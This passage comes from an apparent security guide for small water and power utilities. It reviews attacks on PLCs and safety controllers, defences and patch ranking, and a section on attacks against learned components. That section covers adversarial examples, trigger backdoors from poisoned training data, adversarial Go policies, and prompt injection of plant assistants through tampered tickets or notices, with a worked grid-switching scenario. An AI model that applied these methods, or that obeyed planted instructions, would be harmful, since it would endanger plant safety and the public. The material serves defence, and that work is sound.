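| Triton | Memory of the safety controllers | Nothing unusual until the plant shut down | The safety controllers themselves | Two shutdowns |
| US campaign | PLC programs and displayed values | False values, and no alarms where the attackers had disabled them | Limits, shutdown and alarm logic in the PLC | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |

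Most of these protections depended on a device, file or network that the attackers controlled. At Natanz, the alarms relied on readings from the PLC the attackers had reprogrammed. The Saudi safety controllers accepted new code from an engineering computer the attackers had taken over. At the US sites, the safe limits were in the same project file as the rest of the logic, so anyone who could change how a pump ran could also change when it stopped. In Kyiv, the attackers could send messages to the relays over the network, and the messages failed to reach the right relays only because the attackers made a mistake. The speed attack at Natanz was the exception because the attackers left the protection system alone.

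A protective device can be separate from the controls and still share a channel with them. Engineers can check for this by listing everything that can change the device's program, settings or inputs, and then supposing that an intruder has the laptop used to program the PLC. At the water works, the float switch passes this test because it has no program and cuts the motor's power directly. The supplier's computerised level trip fails the test if engineers set it up with the same laptop, even if it has its own level sensor and power supply.

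### A key switch set to run

Many PLCs have a physical switch with positions such as "program", "remote" and "run". In the run position, the PLC won't accept new programs from the network. The FBI and its partners recommend leaving the switch in run and moving it only for an update. This is a good defence against remote attackers, because they can't turn the switch. The only significant cost is travel, since an engineer has to visit the site for every change.

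At the Saudi plant, the switch on the safety controllers was in the program position when the attackers loaded their code. Turning it back would not necessarily have removed them. According to CISA's analysis of Triton, once the code was in memory, it could keep accepting the attackers' commands whatever the switch position. The July advisory warns that turning the switch to run locks in whatever program the PLC holds, so engineers should check the program first.

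An attacker can also wait for a legitimate update, when the switch has to be in the program position. Symantec found that Stuxnet's unfinished pressure attack tried to copy itself to the PLC whenever an engineer loaded new code. The speed attack tried every 15 minutes. A switch that blocked new programs would have confined it to maintenance periods, but one would have been enough.

The switch usually doesn't lock set points, because operators need to adjust them while the plant runs. An intruder could therefore raise the pump's stop mark from 90 to 100 percent without changing the program. Engineers can prevent this by writing a limit into the program, such as one that rejects any stop mark above 92 percent. With the switch in run, an intruder can't remove that limit over the network. Neither measure would have stopped the attack in Kyiv, because it used only commands that the breakers were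 designed to carry out.

The assumption audit should include the position of every such switch, since staff who are tired of driving to distant sites tend to leave the switches in remote mode. If the PLC can report the position, an alarm can alert the control room when someone moves the switch.

### Comparing the running program with a trusted copy

Engineers can read the program back from a PLC and compare it with a known good copy. Software can do this by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. Different hashes show that something changed but not what, so an engineer then has to compare the two versions. The July advisory recommends using manufacturers' integrity tools and comparing the programs by eye, including the reusable modules and the settings that connect inputs and outputs.

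This comparison would probably have exposed the override code at the US victim, but Stuxnet shows how it can fail. Stuxnet replaced the file that the engineering computer used for all communication with the PLC. The replacement passed on calls to 93 of the original file's 109 functions unchanged and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those for reading and writing code. An engineer who read the program back from an infected PLC therefore got a version without the malicious parts.

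Symantec notes that someone using a clean computer could recognise the infected code. A plant can keep an offline laptop just for this check and never use it for email or for loading programs. The laptop doesn't help if the attacker has changed the PLC's firmware, because the PLC can then return a false copy of its code. Triton's code was in the safety controller's memory alongside the system software, so checking only the engineers' program might have missed it.

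The trusted copy may also contain the attacker's changes. If an intruder alters the program in early March and the water works keeps only the last six month-end backups of the PLC, all six contain the alteration by the end of August. Restoring any of them would put the malicious code back, which is why the advisory tells owners to check a backup before using it. The safest reference is the version the engineer signed off when the plant last passed its tests, kept on a medium that nobody can overwrite. Every approved change then needs a new reference copy, because otherwise every later comparison will show a difference and staff will soon learn to ignore the result.

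Even a perfect comparison doesn't detect what happens between checks. With one check a week, an alteration lasts three and a half days on average before anyone finds it, while the tower takes 42 minutes to overflow. Comparing programs works better for finding an intruder who is waiting than for stopping one who acts immediately. It also doesn't show whether the original program was safe.

A plant can cover part of this gap by monitoring what the controller does. At the water works, a separate device with its own level sensor and a current meter on the pump motor could raise an alarm whenever the pump runs while the level is above 91 percent, without having to detect a change to the PLC's program. At Natanz, an independent speed sensor could have revealed the speed attack within minutes, and Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection. Such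 a device helps only if the intruder can't reprogram it along with the PLC.

### Separate safety networks

Plants with a safety instrumented system can put it on a separate network with its own engineering computer. An intruder in the ordinary control network then has no path to the safety controllers. FireEye recommended this after the Triton attack, in which the attackers reached the safety engineering computer remotely.

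Operators still want to see the safety system's state on their displays, so someone often connects the two networks. A one-way link solves most of the problem. It has a transmitter on the safety side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but no command can come back. A firewall that permits only outgoing readings is cheaper, but an intruder with the administrator's password can reconfigure it to let commands in.

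Even an isolated plant needs a way to load new programs. Early versions of Stuxnet spread through project files that engineers opened on their own computers, and later versions also spread by USB stick and across local networks. Contractors then carried it to other customers on their laptops. Langner therefore regards isolation as a poor defense against this kind of attack. Isolation does stop an intruder who can only work remotely, so it would have been enough at the US sites and probably at the Saudi plant. To stop an attacker who can infect a contractor's laptop, the plant also has to control what people bring in. For example, a second engineer can compare each new safety program with the approved change on a different computer before anyone loads it.

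Separation can also reduce safety if engineers apply it too strictly. A safety controller that receives no data from the rest of the plant needs its own sensors for every hazard it protects against, and an owner who can't afford them may leave some hazards uncovered. A small waterworks can avoid most of this expense because its worst events are simple enough for devices without software, such as a float switch, to handle.

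## Attacks on learned components

Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy can reveal that an intruder has changed it, but not that some input makes the unchanged program do the wrong thing. Any software can have such inputs, but they are especially hard to find in learned components. An engineer can read the rule that stops the pump at 90 percent. A neural network, the most common kind of learned component, is a huge set of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will respond to every input.

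Plants can use learned components to forecast demand, read camera images, look for intruders on the network and answer operators' questions. An attacker can mislead any of these components without reprogramming a PLC.

### Why a good average doesn't limit the worst case

Suppose the water works points a camera at a dial gauge on the tower and trains a network to read the dial. Training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to make the average loss over n example pictures as small as possible:

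- minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ the correct reading, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. Engineers then test the network on pictures they kept out of training. If it reads 99.9 percent of them correctly, that is good evidence that it will read similar pictures well. But it could still misread every picture of a kind that makes up one in a thousand of the test set or is missing from it.

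An attacker looks for exactly those pictures. Starting from a genuine picture x, the attacker keeps θ fixed and searches for the small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

- maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example. The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice.

A simplified network shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of 4,096 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. A positive output means the tower is less than 90 percent full, so the pump may run. A picture of a full tower gives −1. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output rises by 4,096 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 1.6, to 0.6, and the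 pump keeps running. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the output by only √4,096 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.026, so testing with random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but for small changes they often behave enough like one for the attack to work.

Attackers can also put the change on a real object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in about 85 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They tested only the classifier, whereas a self-driving car might also have a map that shows the junction.

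Attackers can also tamper with the training data. Thapa and colleagues warn that a neural network trained on doctored data can misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and so pass its tests because the test data don't contain that trigger. Training data can also create a blind spot without any tampering. If a plant trains an intrusion detector on a month of its network traffic while an intruder is already inside, the detector will treat the intruder's connections as normal.

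### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The clearest evidence that great average skill can hide such a weakness comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups of them by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

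In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs had to follow the rules of Go. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

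A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

This attacker loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to be useful as a warning.

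People can use the same trick. One author, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server, without help from a computer. The paper's evidence concerns experts, but in a later summary, *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that amateurs can win this way.

Training the second attacker took as much computing as one graphics processor does in about 2,200 days, or 14 percent of what KataGo's own training took. With 256 processors, it would take nine days. That much computing is beyond a casual intruder but not a government. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the authors know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

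### Three defences that failed

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go AIs and broke each one by training new attackers. Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because an attacker has few possible moves and a novice can learn to avoid the ring trick.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who started a small share of the program's training games from positions that contain such rings. KataGo then stopped losing to the original attacker. When the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended version, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent, and this training took only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. The developer added positions from newer attacks, but another attacker still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The researchers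 also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules.

The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against that defender. Each defender soon won more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had trained on, but the final attacker still beat the final defender in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The arms race did make the program harder to beat when it had time to search. A fresh attacker with less than 5 percent of the defender's training won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

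The third defence used a different type of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which analyse the board in small neighbourhoods, so they might have trouble with a ring that spans much of it. The team trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new attacker beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Others have combined the two types, and *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) includes a test of such a hybrid against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of this kind was more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still vulnerable.

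Most of the successful new attacks again used a ring, but with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside it. Humans find these variants no harder to defend against than the original. The networks had learned to handle the examples without learning how to defend against rings in general.

Retraining a learned component on examples of a past attack is therefore likely to protect against a repeat of that attack and little more. Attackers will rarely be able to practise on a plant's own model as freely as these researchers did, but they can buy the same product or copy a public model that the vendor used, and practise on that.

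In the experiments, defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power in the arms race as training the defenders.

### Testing with an attacker who adapts

A defence tested only on old attacks will look better than it is. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews how this has happened with image classifiers. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks, and all but one proved less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

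Gradient masking is a common reason that defences seem stronger in tests than they are. Many attacks use the gradient, the slope of the model's loss, to decide how to change each pixel. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient, which stops these attacks from finding an image that fools the model, but the image still exists and another method can find it. Other defences alter the input at random, and testers may try too few random versions to find one that fails.

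Averages over several kinds of attack can mislead too, because the attacker will choose the kind that works best. Talluri cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case performance was below random guessing. In his own measurements, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points.

The same problem affects learned defences in industrial plants. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attackers on an industrial test system reduced the detection rate of learned intrusion detectors by 17 to 28 percent without inside knowledge, and by up to 99.95 percent with full knowledge.

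Since the Go experiments, researchers have used similar arms races to train language models, with more success. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model that was trained against an attacker and then tested with four attack methods that adapt their prompts to it. The attacks succeeded in 45 to 62 percent of cases against the original model and 7 to 25 percent against the defended one. The defence did worst against the only method that doesn't aim for readable prompts, a type of attack that was not its main focus.

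That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If an attacker makes ten different requests, each with an independent 7 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), the defended models' resistance to attacks outside their training rose almost steadily during the arms race. However, the attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, and, as in Go, the range of attacks used in training limits the breadth of the defence. The attackers' successes also didn't always carry over to other models.

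A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, whether they could revise their attack after each failure, and how long they tried. The most useful number is the success rate of the best attack, not the average across all attacks.

### What robustness costs

Training a network to resist adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. Depending on the test, the robust models were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, partly because they used weaker network designs. The gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 4.0 to 14.0 points where the design matched exactly, which is the best measure of the accuracy lost to robustness itself.

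In a standard test with ten kinds of small pictures, the most robust model classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. At those error rates, if the camera at the water works took one picture a minute, the robust model would misread about 92 pictures a day and the ordinary model about 7. A standard set of attacks reduced the robust model's accuracy to 75.3 percent, and an adaptive attacker might reduce it further.

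For a water tower, the float switch protects better and costs less. The choice is harder for jobs no simple sensor can do, such as finding damaged insulators in photographs of power lines. There, an owner who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the more accurate model and have a person check any finding that would lead to a dangerous action.

### Learned controllers

Unlike a classifier, a controller with a memory can carry a mistake about one image into later decisions. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four learned controllers in 20 simulated tasks, such as pressing a button with a robot arm or balancing a pole on a cart. The controllers work from camera images and use a learned world model to predict how the scene will change. The attackers knew everything about the controller and could alter each image slightly.

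Without interference, the four controllers completed 97 to 100 percent of the robot-arm tasks. Averaged over a range of interference strengths, the most robust controller completed 87 percent with random noise and about 56 percent under optimised attacks. In the balancing and movement tasks, it averaged 82 percent of the maximum score with noise and 38 percent under attack.

In 32 of the 80 combinations of controller and task, attackers did the most harm by lowering the controller's internal estimate of how well the task was going. The obvious attack, pushing the controller's action away from the right one, was the most damaging in only 12. A test that tries only to change the action directly can therefore miss the worst attack.

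Timing also made a large difference. Altering the first half of the images generally did more damage than altering the second half, because early errors stayed in the controller's memory. In a smaller set of tasks, the most robust controller's average score was 0.58 when the attackers altered every image and 0.94 when they altered only every fourth. Regular genuine images apparently let the controller correct earlier errors. A second camera with its own cable might have the same effect, although the experiment didn't include one.

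Simple defences, such as compressing or smoothing the images, restored some performance, but less once the attackers took them into account. Smoothing helped more with sliding a plate, which stays visible when blurred, than with balancing a thin pole, which blurring hides.

Keeping the controller secret offers limited protection. In one task, images designed to mislead one controller also disrupted the other three.

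All of this took place in simulation, and few attackers will know a plant's controller so well. Many plant controllers receive a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels. In the weighted-sum example, the attacker's influence grew with the number of inputs, so giving a learned controller only the readings it needs reduces that influence. Limits on each reading and a simple backup controller reduce the risk further.

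### Planted instructions and false facts

Some operators are starting to use assistants based on language models. To answer a question about a pump, such an assistant may retrieve passages from manuals, maintenance tickets and suppliers' notices, which the model then processes together with the question as a single text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the information in a document from commands that someone has hidden there, so an attacker who can edit a maintenance ticket may be able to give the assistant orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

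An attacker can also plant a false fact, such as a wrong pressure limit, instead of an instruction. A filter for hidden commands won't catch it, because the sentence looks like any other line in a manual.

Talluri cites two sets of tests that measured how planted instructions affect AI models, both on older models. In one, with 97 tasks and 629 attacks, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 69 to 45 percent. In the other, a version of GPT-4 was vulnerable 24 percent of the time. Newer models may resist better, but operators need evidence about the model their plant uses.

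Planted instructions can have physical effects. In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate lights, shutters and a boiler in a home. The demonstration did not involve a plant, and the intruders at the Polish and American sites did not need to deceive an AI assistant.

### A hypothetical switching decision

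Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a tampered document leads a grid operator's assistant to recommend unsafe switching. The three-bus grid from the forged-meter example illustrates how this could happen. Customers at bus 3 use 0.30, of which 0.20 arrives on the direct line from bus 1 and 0.10 through bus 2. The direct line can safely carry 0.22.

1. An attacker changes one figure in a supplier's notice, which now states that the direct line can carry 0.35 after an upgrade.
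2. On a stormy night, a repair crew asks to switch off the line between buses 1 and 2. The operator has dozens of alarms on the screen and asks the assistant whether this is safe.
3. The assistant finds the notice. It calculates correctly that the direct line would have to carry the whole 0.30 and answers that this is within the limit.
4. The operator switches off the line. The direct line now carries 36 percent more than it safely can.
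5. If a protective relay disconnects the overloaded line, bus 3 loses all its power. If someone has already raised the relay's setting to match the false notice, the line overheats instead.
6. Staff ask the assistant what went wrong, and it gives them the same false limit.

The attacker never enters the control network. Throughout the attack, the meters are accurate, the state estimator has nothing to flag, and the assistant's arithmetic is right.

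A digital signature on the notice would reveal a change made after the supplier signed it, but not one made before. Human approval is also weak protection here, because the operator who approves the switching knows only the assistant's answer. Approval helps if the operator has to look up the line's limit elsewhere.

The best protection is an ordinary program that reads the limits from a protected register and blocks any switching that would exceed them. Control-centre software can already check how an outage would affect the rest of the grid, as the software that Teixeira and colleagues tested did. The scenario is therefore most plausible at a small operator without such software, or where staff copy limits from the assistant into the software.

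### Why research defences may not suit a plant

AI security researchers usually work with repeatable experiments, models they can inspect and attackers whose abilities they define in advance. Thapa and colleagues list nine conditions that make a plant different.

| Condition at the plant | What it means for an AI defence |
|---|---|
| Continuous operation | It can't interrupt the process |
| Few opportunities for testing | Staff can seldom retrain the model or try attacks on it |
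| Partial view of the system | Staff may see a model's answers but not how it reached them |
| Old equipment | Modern defences may not run on it |
| Mixed office and plant data | Related events are hard to match |
| Closed vendor products | The owner can't examine the model or its training data |
| Strict timing | A slow model may answer too late |
| Low tolerance for false alarms | Frequent errors cause shutdowns or lead staff to ignore alerts |
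| Little time to intervene | An alert has to make clear what to do |

Several of these conditions rule out the defences that researchers test most often. Retraining on adversarial examples requires access to the model, which a closed product doesn't allow. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining, like those in Go, require a copy of the model and a lot of computing power, so in practice the vendor has to run them.

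False alarms can make even an accurate detector useless. If a detector checks the network once a minute and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand checks, staff will investigate more than 500 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once a year, almost every alarm will be false.

Thapa and colleagues also argue that operators should measure the time from the start of an incident to its containment, not just how fast a detector responds. At the water works, the last 50 cubic metres of the tower fill in 42 minutes. If a detector notices a problem in one second, but the operator needs 15 minutes to confirm it and another 30 to get permission to stop the pump, the tower overflows before permission arrives. Letting the operator stop the pump without asking would help more than a faster detector.

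The list comes from a qualitative review of 226 sources, so it describes obstacles without measuring how common they are. The review has the least evidence on how AI failures spread from one infrastructure system to another, with only 23 sources.

### Limits on what an assistant may do

In 2025, several governments published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, available from CISA. In passages that Thapa and colleagues quote, the governments warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that much of the older equipment lacks the standard data formats and computing power that AI needs. AI alarms can also distract operators and add to their mental load.

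Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for dangerous or irreversible actions, in which an AI system has only the access and authority it needs and people can reverse what it does. A waterworks could start with an assistant that can read manuals and past readings but has no connection for sending commands. The assistant could show the source and date of every figure it gives, so the operator can check a limit before relying on it. If the waterworks later lets the assistant propose set points, the limits in the PLC's program should still apply to them.

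Staff may also use public chatbots without telling anyone, for instance to interpret an alarm or write a few lines of PLC code. This can send plant details to an outside company and bring unchecked advice into the control room. With only a ban, staff may keep using chatbots in secret, so Thapa and colleagues suggest giving them an approved tool that keeps records. During the assumption audit, auditors should ask operators which AI tools they used in the past month and what they pasted into them.

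## Deciding what to repair first

An audit can easily find more problems than a small plant can fix in a year. Changing a default password takes a few minutes, but fixing a flaw in PLC or firewall software takes longer because the vendor has to write a patch and the plant may have to stop the process to install it. Attackers sometimes start using a flaw before it becomes public, and the next planned shutdown may be months away. The owner has to decide which flaws can't wait for that shutdown and what to do about the others until then.

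### From discovery to an installed patch

A flaw usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone finds it. A researcher tells the vendor, while an attacker keeps it secret.
2. The vendor writes a patch and tests it.
3. The vendor publishes the patch, and the flaw gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws. Attackers can now compare the old and new versions of the software, which shows them where the flaw is.
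4. The owner finds out that the plant has the affected software.
5. Engineers test the patch, wait for a shutdown and install it.

Delays can start with the vendor. *Launched* (2026), a summary of Dragos' annual report, says that in several incidents Dragos worked on, the company told vendors about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere. The report also found that 25 percent of OT advisories in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another remedy. Some equipment never gets a patch, for instance because the vendor has stopped updating it (*To Patch or Not to Patch*, 2025).

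The best recent figures for the last step come from a survey of more than 250 decision-makers in energy, utilities, manufacturing and transport, reported in Kaspersky's *7% of industrial organizations tackle vulnerabilities only when necessary* (2025). It found that 31.4 percent patch their OT systems monthly, 46.9 percent every few months and 12.4 percent once or twice a year. Kaspersky sells security products, and the survey covered how often organisations patch, not how long each patch waited. But a patch released on a random date waits, on average, half the interval between patching rounds, which is about two weeks with monthly patching, six weeks with quarterly patching and six months with one shutdown a year, plus any time for testing.

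Attackers often exploit a flaw before a plant can patch it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that Garrity's company, VulnCheck, added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23 percent of them by the day of publication, so even an instant patch would have come too late for those. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A plant that shuts down once a year has a 22 percent chance (80/365) of a shutdown within 80 days of publication. The report covers all kinds of software, and a third of the flaws were in systems for managing websites, so its figures are only a rough guide for a plant.

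*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations set a target time for installing critical patches and track how long they actually take, while keeping the safeguards that prevent a bad update from causing downtime. A waterworks could record when each patch came out, was noticed, passed its tests and was installed. If patches typically go unnoticed for ten weeks, an extra shutdown to install them won't help much.

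### AI-written attack scripts

In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A). The advisory describes attackers who use public scanning services to find Siemens PLCs reachable from the Internet. The attackers use AI to write scripts that can read and change a PLC's memory, settings and program, and they disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. The PLC models they target include safety controllers.

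The agencies don't identify the attackers or report any damage. They judge that the attackers are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts, but give no measurements.

A patch alone wouldn't stop these attackers, because they also get in through default or barely configured logins. Taking a PLC off the open Internet is more useful than updating it. Some owners don't know that their PLCs are exposed. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports one expert's view that the advisory acknowledges most PLC users don't know, because an outside supplier created the exposure. The agencies say only that owners who rely on such suppliers "may not realize" it.

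An AI company can refuse to help an attacker or close the attacker's account, but it can't do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight models*). The UK's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). If a closed model can first exploit some kind of flaw in May, attackers may be able to do the same with a downloaded model by December, when a plant that installs patches only during its April shutdown would still be waiting to fix the flaw.

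AI models are already good at the comparison in step 3. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It built another 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. Epoch AI then ran a similar test on an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, using Firefox fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

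Plants depend on ordinary software such as Windows and Firefox, as well as the software that runs their pumps. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) reviewed the nearly 1,400 flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. They classed only two as flaws in industrial control software, but estimated that 65 percent could plausibly be present in a plant. For example, the computer that engineers use to program PLCs usually has an ordinary operating system and a web browser.

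It is less clear how much AI has changed real attacks. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in the two previous years. He concludes that the effect of AI so far has been "real but modest". Google's researchers are more worried. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that they counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and that they think attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. Garrity and Google count differently, and neither includes attackers who simply log in with a default password.

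### More flaws than anyone can fix

Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and the CVE catalogue has grown quickly as a result. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI.

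Finding a flaw is now often easier than getting it fixed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had found 23,019 possible flaws, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVE entries. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries by 9 November. A finding without an entry may be a false alarm, or the software's maintainers may have fixed it quietly or not yet fixed it. A fix to a shared library reaches a plant only after the PLC vendor includes it in a product update and the plant installs the update. Machine-checked proofs could prevent some of these flaws before the software is delivered.

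About 1.4 percent of flaws are exploited, according to VulnCheck. Garrity calculated this figure by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period by the number newly published in it. Many of the exploited flaws were older, and attackers may not exploit this year's flaws until next year, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that attackers will ever use a flaw published today. The ratio was 2.7 percent in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because the number of published flaws has grown so fast.

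Still, most flaws will probably never matter to a given plant. Suppose one in a thousand of this year's entries affects something at the water works. The site would then have about 100 flaws to deal with, or two a week, but it stops its pump for maintenance only once a year.

### Four questions for ranking flaws

Most people start with the severity score, a number from 0 to 10 that mainly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much control it gives an attacker over the computer. The published score is the same for every owner, whether the computer doses chlorine or prints invoices. It can also be wrong. Dragos found errors in the scores of many industrial flaws in 2025. Its *OT Vulnerability Management* puts the share at 15 percent, while another of its publications puts it at 25 percent.

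In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. According to the security company Tenable, the order, BOD 26-04, bases a flaw's priority on whether the device is exposed, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much technical damage it does. Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. The order doesn't bind a town's waterworks, but CISA encourages other organizations to follow it.

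A plant should care more about what happens to the water than what happens to the computer. Start by setting aside any flaw that can't affect the process, even through another device. Then sort the rest by these questions, using each one only to break ties in the one before:

1. Can someone outside reach the device? Count modems, radio links and suppliers' connections.
2. Have attackers already used the flaw? A "no" means only that nobody has reported it.
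3. What is the worst physical result if an attacker exploits it?
4. Does anything that the attacker can't switch off limit that result?

The one exception should be a reachable flaw that could injure people and has no other safeguard against it. It should be repaired first even if nobody is known to have exploited it.

Here are five invented flaws at the water works, in order of severity score.

| Flaw | Score | Reachable from outside | Known to be exploited | Worst physical result | Other protection | Repair order |
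|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports computer runs any program sent to it | 9.8 | Yes | Yes | None | One-way link from the control network | 5 |
| Firewall lets outsiders skip the login | 9.1 | Yes | Yes | Wrong chlorine dose | Key switch and limits on set points in the PLC | 2 |
| Well PLC accepts a new program without a password | 8.8 | Only past the firewall | No | Wrong chlorine dose | Key switch set to run | 4 |
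| One bad radio message stops the tower's RTU | 7.5 | Yes, by radio | No | Tower runs dry | Staff can run the pump by hand | 3 |
| Modem on the doser lets strangers change the feed rate | 6.5 | Yes | Yes | Wrong chlorine dose | Only the dosing pump's top speed | 1 |

The modem has the lowest score because the flaw gives an attacker control of just one setting, but that setting determines how much chlorine goes into the town's water. The technician can unplug the modem the same afternoon, without a patch or a shutdown, and phone the supplier when the tank runs low.

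The firewall comes next, and its severity score was a good guide. Staff can patch it that evening while the pump keeps running, although nobody will be able to log in remotely for a while. They should then look for signs of an earlier break-in, because the patch won't remove an intruder.

If the RTU fails, the PLC stops the pump once the last level message it received is more than ten minutes old. The tower is then between 40 and 90 percent full, which is enough water for 3.7 to 8.3 hours on an ordinary afternoon. That gives someone time to drive to the well and run the pump by hand, if an alarm goes off and somebody is on call.

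The PLC repair can wait for the shutdown as long as the PLC's key switch stays in the run position. In any other position, only the firewall protects its program from attackers. The firewall flaw also gives outsiders a route to the PLC flaw. Because flaws can combine in this way, the owner should rank the list again after every repair or change.

The reports computer comes last in the technician's queue, despite having the highest score and known attacks, because nothing can travel back through the one-way link. The office can patch it whenever it is convenient, and probably should, since a thief could still copy its files.

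Vendors often don't suggest temporary measures like unplugging the modem. Huff and colleagues found that only 13 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue came with a specific alternative to patching. They worked out 252 alternatives of their own for 198 flaws, and the most common was to divide the network so that attackers can't reach the device. Teaching staff to be careful rated much lower, because attackers can exploit about three quarters of the OT-relevant flaws without anyone at the plant clicking on anything. The ratings are expert judgements that have had little testing.

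Dragos sorts industrial flaws in a similar way. It concluded that about 3 percent of the 2025 flaws needed immediate action, 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or be handled with other protections, and 27 percent weren't worth repairing. Dragos sells help with this sorting, so it has an interest in the result, but it had at least as much reason to call more flaws urgent.

### How much to spend

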